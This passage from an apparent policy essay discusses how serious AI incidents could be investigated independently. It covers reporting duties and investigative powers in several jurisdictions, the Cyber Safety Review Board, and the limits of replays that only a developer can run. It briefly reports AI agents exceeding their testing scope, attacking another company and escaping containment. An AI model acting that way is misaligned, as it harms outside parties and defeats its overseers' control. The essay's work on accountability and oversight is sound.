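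This comes much closer to the NTSB's editorial independence, but redactions can still stop readers from checking a conclusion. METR's November study, done separately from the new arrangement, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up too. An incident report could raise a similar problem if the explanation involved secret training methods.

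Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. It still cannot do this work unless the companies give it access.

UK AISI, a government institute, had a different advantage. The incident happened during tests it was running, so it did not need a developer's permission to find out what had happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of the institute's 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this in August, and in October it and Anthropic published separate analyses. But AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its usual practice at the time, so it was partly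 investigating itself. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to avoid this kind of conflict.

### Duties to report and powers to investigate

Governments have done more to make companies report AI incidents than to equip anyone to investigate them.

| Jurisdiction | Duty to report | Power to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | None in general, though some sectors have their own rules | Congress, courts and agencies can compel evidence for their own purposes |
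| California | Developers of the most advanced models must report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days | The state can enforce the law, but has no specialist accident board |
| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models; high-risk systems, once those rules apply | The Commission can demand information and access to general-purpose models |
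| United Kingdom | None in general | Existing regulators within their own fields; AISI relies on agreements with developers |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not have qualified on that ground, although the law has other categories. Even if a company complied fully, the public might learn little about why its agents had attacked another firm.

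The EU's AI Act comes closest to allowing a compulsory rerun. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce requests for documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. If that material is not enough to judge whether a provider is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and fine a provider that refuses.

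These powers might not cover the most important model in the Hugging Face case. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release that one. The powers also don't ensure that an old snapshot still works. And the Commission both enforces the rules and investigates breaches, so an inquiry might have to criticise the Commission's own supervision.

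In the United States, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and several attorneys general have expressed interest, but none of them is an accident investigator. Arnold and Llerena argue that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. Prosecutors can compel evidence, but their job is to decide whether someone broke the law. A civil court can order a company to preserve and hand over millions of logs, as happened in the New York Times case, but only after someone sues, and only for evidence relevant to the lawsuit.

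Members of Congress have also questioned OpenAI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions as part of a planned subcommittee investigation, with answers due by 1 October. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had restricted any information for METR and Redwood. He also requested a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, which would help answer the question about a broader pattern that was excluded from METR's investigation. A company can decline to answer a senator's letter, though a committee can follow up with a subpoena. Committee staff would still need outside help to design and interpret a counterfactual rerun.

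Reuters (2026) reported two proposals in the House of Representatives within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models. The other bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to security auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce. Either might prevent harm, but stopping a model doesn't explain its behaviour, and a security audit identifies possible failures rather than the causes of past ones. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, with the power to compel documents and testimony, staff able to examine the systems involved, and the ability to work with groups such as METR.

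### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried to copy the NTSB for software. A 2021 executive order required the Department of Homeland Security to establish a Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work the following year. The board had no subpoena power, and its members were senior officials and experts from private companies who kept their ordinary jobs while serving.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board produced useful work even though it had no legal power to make companies co-operate. Its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service found that the breach had been preventable and criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft had co-operated with the review, but it had good reasons to, including that the US government was a customer, and a company with less to lose might have refused.

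In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board while they were examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies. Congress had not created the board, so the department could stop its work without a vote in Congress. An AI investigation body would be better protected from this if Congress wrote its powers and duties into law.

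It would also need permanent staff. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, which argues for adapting aviation's methods to cybersecurity, stresses that investigating failures in complex systems is a skill people have to develop. Part-time members who meet for an occasional review have little chance to develop it because they get far less practice than the NTSB's investigators.

### A replay that only the developer can run

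Authority may matter more than replayability, because outsiders must trust the developer's account of even a perfect replay if only the developer can run it. The Hugging Face case supports this. OpenAI kept the research model's checkpoints, so a rerun may have been technically possible, but the investigators had no power to require one. A developer that runs its own experiments can also choose which edits to try and which results to publish, even if every published figure is accurate.

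Outsiders could make it harder for wrong results to go unnoticed by repeating only a sample of a developer's reruns. Suppose a developer reports 100 counterfactual reruns, and 10 of the results are wrong. An investigator who repeats 20 chosen at random has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the wrong ones. This would not reveal experiments that the developer had left out, so the investigator would also need a full record of the developer's experiments, and probably some power to demand it.

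But authority can't replace missing evidence. The NTSB had all its powers when it first investigated United 585, but it couldn't find a cause because the valve was too badly damaged. An AI investigator with a subpoena would do no better if the harness had never saved the context or the provider had deleted the snapshot. The investigator would also need to know which edits were worth testing. METR was at OpenAI by invitation, and it learned a great deal because it had good logs and people who knew how to check them.

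Accident investigators often test parts at the manufacturer's own plant, using its equipment and engineers. If AI investigators had similar authority over testing, they could choose the edits, watch the company's staff run them on a sealed copy, and keep all the results. They could do this with OpenAI's research model if its checkpoints still work, but for now they would need OpenAI's agreement.
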